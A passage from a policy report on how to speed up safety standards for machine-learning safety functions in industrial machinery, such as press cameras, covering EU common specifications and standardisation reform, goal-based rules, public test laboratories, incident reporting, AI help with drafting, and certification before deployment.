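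Officials would find it as hard as a committee would to decide which images make up a fair test for the press camera. They might do better at deciding how many misses are acceptable, because that is partly a political judgement and the Commission, unlike a committee of engineers, answers to elected politicians.

In May 2025 the European Commission proposed a bill on common specifications in seven product laws, including the Machinery Regulation. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Questions and answers on the Single Market Strategy* presents the bill as a stopgap for when standards are unavailable, until a broader reform is ready. In March 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, circulated a table for negotiations on the bill.

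Industry associations objected in a *Joint statement on the Commission’s proposal on Common Specifications* that the bill would create a parallel structure and undermine the partnership between public authorities and private standards bodies. Engineers might see less reason to spend years on a committee if officials could replace their work. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency Kommerskollegium, warns that introducing these specifications before the broader reform could cause fragmentation. It also points to an unresolved copyright problem. ISO sells its standards, but anyone may read EU law for free, so the Commission can't simply copy an ISO text into a regulation.

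The Commission proposed the broader reform on 6 October 2026. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), it would:

- set clearer deadlines for the standards that the Commission requests, with common specifications as a fallback;
- let companies use interim deliverables to support a claim of conformity while a full standard is unfinished;
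- allow more use of technical specifications from outside the official European bodies, under certain conditions;
- let other standards organisations help when the need is urgent or highly specialised.

The change to interim deliverables could matter most for industrial AI. A Technical Specification, TS 22440, will contain the requirements for class II components, and a European version might help manufacturers long before a full standard is ready. The legal protection it gave them would depend on the final law.

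The Commission estimates that the whole package would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Part of that saving may need no new law. CEN and CENELEC's *Updated CEN CENELEC follow up to IMCO structured dialogue with EVP Séjourné* puts the average time from request to citation at 6.1 years, based on 2024 data. The last 1.2 years came after publication. CEN and CENELEC took 0.3 years to offer the standard for citation, and the Commission took 0.9 years to process it. The two bodies now offer standards immediately, and the Commission has cut its processing time to 0.7 years. Together these changes save about half a year, a quarter of the estimated cut.

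Drafting and consensus-building are harder to shorten. They typically take about three of the six years, according to Product Compliance Institute's *Results of the evaluation of the EU standardization strategy* (2025). Clearer deadlines may discourage delay, but JTC 21 missed both the original and extended deadlines for the AI Act's standards.

OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, welcomed the reform because the current rules have adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC support faster standards but fear that parts of the proposal would fragment and weaken the system, according to the Italian news digest Zazoom Social News (*CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione*, 2026).

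EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), an article from the small-business association SMEunited, argues that the proposal could reduce small firms' role to supporting EU legislation. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published with SMEunited and a builders' federation on 3 December, supports the aims but calls for stronger representation. The Commission says the reform would strengthen the standards bodies' duty to include small firms, researchers and civil society. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission also wants an expert centre to steer the system. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the reform, so it may come too late to help with the AI Act's December 2027 deadline.

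### Goals that last and methods that change

A committee could write a lasting safety goal into a standard and keep the test methods somewhere easier to revise. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (2001), a paper by British aviation regulators and safety consultants, illustrates this approach with the example of a cliff. A conventional rule might require a rail one metre high along the edge, whereas a goal-based rule would require that people be kept from falling off. Under the goal-based rule, someone who invents a better barrier can use it without waiting for a new rule.

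For the press camera, the main text might require the system to stop the press before a hand reaches the danger zone, and set a maximum failure rate. A separate list of test methods would specify the images, lighting and gloves to use. If manufacturers switched to a new kind of sensor, the committee could revise the list without changing the goal. This addresses the problem of changing technology, and could let the committee publish before it has a method for every type of camera.

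Small aircraft regulation offers a working precedent. In 2017 the FAA replaced many of its detailed design rules for small aircraft with broader safety goals. Industry committees at the standards body ASTM International write the methods for meeting those goals, and the FAA decides which to accept, so a method can change without a new regulation. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because engineers already knew how to test wings and seats. UL 4600, which leaves the choice of tests to the developer, reached its third edition within three years of the first, which suggests that a goal-based standard can also change quickly.

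At ISO and IEC, the methods would be quicker to revise in a separate Technical Specification, which needs only one eight-week ballot, than in an annex. An annex is part of the standard, so revising it ordinarily requires the same votes. The car industry's committee is doing something similar by writing two Technical Reports to accompany ISO/PAS 8800. The ICC would go further and leave detailed practical guides to community projects outside the formal process. That would be quicker, but a notified body might give such guides little weight.

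A standard that sets a goal such as "detect people reliably", without a method for showing that the goal has been met, is of limited use to a manufacturer. A small company would have to guess how much evidence an assessor will want, and the European Commission expects harmonised standards to contain reproducible tests. A reasonable compromise is to include at least one accepted method in the first edition and add others as they become available, though this works only if the committee can find a first method.

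### Public money for tests and experts

Public funding is one of the few proposals that could help create a test that doesn't yet exist. Suppose a committee wants the press camera to miss fewer than one hand in 1,000 in each combination of five kinds of glove, four lighting conditions, six skin tones and five camera angles. That makes 600 combinations, and each needs about 3,000 independent images without a miss, or 1.8 million in total. Few manufacturers would pay for this on their own, but a public laboratory could build the collection once and test every manufacturer's cameras with it. The laboratory would have to keep the images secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them.

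NIST is building something similar for AI in general. Kelley (2026) reported in July, in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation platform will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. In November, NIST's CAISSI unit asked for comments by February 2027 on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift usually means the extra ability people gain from using a system. Research on uplift may improve the design of AI experiments, but it will not measure how often a factory's camera fails to detect a glove.

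Governments could also supply experts. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that government AI safety institutes are well placed for this because they have technical staff, international contacts and the authority to bring companies together. It compares three groups of countries that could write standards with the institutes' help:

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise |
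|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded governments | High | Low | High |
| The US and China, perhaps with others | Medium | Medium | High |
| Wide membership, like SC 42's | Low | High | Low |

These ratings are judgements, but they show the difficulty of setting standards quickly and getting them widely accepted. A small group might agree on a safety limit within months, but regulators and buyers in other countries might then ignore it. The policy brief suggests using different groups for different kinds of standard, with the institutes taking part in each. It also notes that the institutes had done little standards work by 2024.

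The main reason to doubt this plan for industrial AI is that the institutes mostly study the most advanced general models. Their experts may know little about presses, and there may be too few machine safety engineers to lend. Governments could instead fund existing workplace safety laboratories, such as the German institute where Steimers and Bömer worked. Either the institutes or these laboratories could run the tests and let the committee decide how much risk to accept, which would limit the government's control over the standard.

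### Shared incident reports

Committees need to know how learned components fail in use, but manufacturers have few reasons to tell them. If 40 of 60 reported detection failures involved grey gloves against grey metal, a committee would know which images to add to its test. Incident reports could also prompt the committee to start work earlier, which would save more time than shortening the ballot period.

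In May 2026 more than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It lists evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for future work.

Some compulsory reporting already exists. In 2021 the American car safety regulator NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance. The EU's Machinery Regulation will require records of safety-related decisions. These records could also help, but manufacturers will not have to pool them. The Regulation's rules on reporting AI accidents are still to come.

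Incident reports need to include how many units are in use and for how long, because ten misses a year from 1,000 cameras imply a rate per camera 100 times as high as ten from 100,000. They should also record the model version, because retraining may have fixed the fault or introduced another.

Manufacturers may fear that competitors or injured workers' lawyers will use the reports against them. Aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others, removed identifying details and shared the lessons. The FAA generally does not penalise people who promptly report unintentional violations. A similar scheme could work for factories if an independent body ran it. It would not capture misses that nobody noticed, which are probably the majority.

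### AI help with drafts and comments

AI could also take over some of the committee's clerical work. Current models can turn notes into a full draft, compare its definitions with those in other standards and group similar comments. ISO and IEC are developing machine-readable standards through their joint SMART programme, which should make such comparisons easier. Neither they nor the national standards bodies seem to have published a trial measuring how much time AI saves in drafting or resolving comments.

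The closest evidence comes from government consultations. In 2025 the UK government reported that its AI tool Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, with results nearly identical to those of officials. SAE's first ballot on the aviation standard for machine learning drew a similar number of comments, about 1,800. At ten minutes each, reading and sorting them would take one person 300 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work.

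An AI tool that sorts comments could show that 200 of them concern the same disagreement between the FAA and EASA, and might suggest a compromise, but the two agencies would still have to accept it. A summary that left out a minority's objection could lead the chair to find consensus where there was none, so a committee secretary would need to check the tool's output against the original comments.

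If members also use AI to write longer and more frequent comments, the committee may save no time. Confidentiality is an easier problem, because ISO and IEC could run the tools on their own systems instead of letting experts paste unpublished drafts into public chatbots.

### A 36-month project with three changes

Suppose ISO accepts a project for a standard on cameras that stop an industrial machine when they detect a person, and the project takes the full 36 months from acceptance to the final-draft stage. The committee starts from a zero draft, then moves most of the test methods into a separate document, and finally uses AI. The table shows how long each kind of work takes after each change. All the figures are assumptions except those for the last kind of work, which follow from ISO's ordinary timetable.

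| Work | Ordinary project | With a zero draft | Methods also moved | AI help added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the first text | 8 months | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Trials of test methods | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Agreeing how many misses to allow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Resolving comments | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Votes, comment periods and translation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **Total** | **36** | **31** | **25** | **22** |

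The zero draft saves five months because members start with an existing text, although they still need time to adapt it. Moving the methods saves six months because the committee tests only one reference method before publishing and leaves the others for later. Using AI saves another month of writing and two months of handling comments.

The three changes do not affect 17 of the original 36 months: seven for votes and other fixed steps, four for agreeing on a limit, and six for proving that the first test method works. If proving the test method took three years instead, a perfect zero draft would make little difference.

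The savings are also smaller than they look. Moving six months of trials to another document helps manufacturers whose cameras suit the first method, but the others still have to wait. The 36 months also leave out NIST's earlier work on the zero draft. The proposal vote and the steps after the final draft add about eight months more, and citation in the EU could add another eight.

In the first section's example, a company began selling a press camera 13 years before a standard covered it. Shortening the standards project by 14 months would have reduced that lag to just under 12 years. If the committee had also started five years earlier, and a workable test had existed by then, the lag would have been less than seven years.

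### Making deployment wait for proof

Regulators could require a manufacturer to prove that a learned safety function works before anyone relies on it, as they do for aircraft. This would change who bears the risk while a standard is being developed, whereas the other proposals try to shorten the wait. Companies would also have a stronger reason to fund the research if they could not sell a product without an accepted test. But commercial pressure does not guarantee quick results, as the aviation standard for machine learning has been in development for about seven years.

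The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to examine certain learned safety functions before sale, but notified bodies still lack agreed criteria for doing so.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose a more elaborate system for autonomous robots, which so far exists only on paper. An assessor would first check the robot's AI model, then test abilities such as awareness of its surroundings and interaction with people. Finally, the robot would receive permission for particular tasks and places. After that, its operator would keep measuring how far it had moved from the behaviour and conditions covered by its certificate:

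Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

Here B is the certified range, S(t) is the robot's state at time t, and d is the distance between them, which is zero while the robot stays within the range. If a palletising robot's own behaviour drifted too far, it would lose some permissions or have to pass new tests. If the warehouse changed instead, for example with new lighting, the assessor would have to certify the robot for the new conditions or revise the permitted ones. A collision or excessive force would make the robot move to a safe state immediately, without waiting for any calculation.

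In their paper for the company Wybe Labs, Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody can measure this distance directly. Operators would have to rely on indirect signs, such as sensor logs and changes in the model's outputs. Someone would still need to show that these signs give warning before the robot becomes dangerous, which is much the same problem as finding a test for the original certificate.

Waiting can also lead to avoidable deaths or injuries if the new system is safer than the old one. Suppose a group of factories has ten hand injuries a year with its existing guards. A camera system that uses machine learning might halve that number, in which case each year of delay causes five avoidable injuries, or double it, in which case each year of delay prevents ten. A regulator who thinks the two outcomes are equally likely should wait, but should also try to find out quickly whether the cameras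 would reduce injuries or increase them.

One way to do so is to install the press camera without letting it control anything, as with the runway camera described earlier. A conventional light curtain would keep protecting the worker while a computer recorded whether the camera would have stopped the press in time. The light curtain would also reveal many of the camera's misses, including those that would otherwise go unnoticed because nobody was hurt. Failure-free hours from a large fleet would then be much better evidence.
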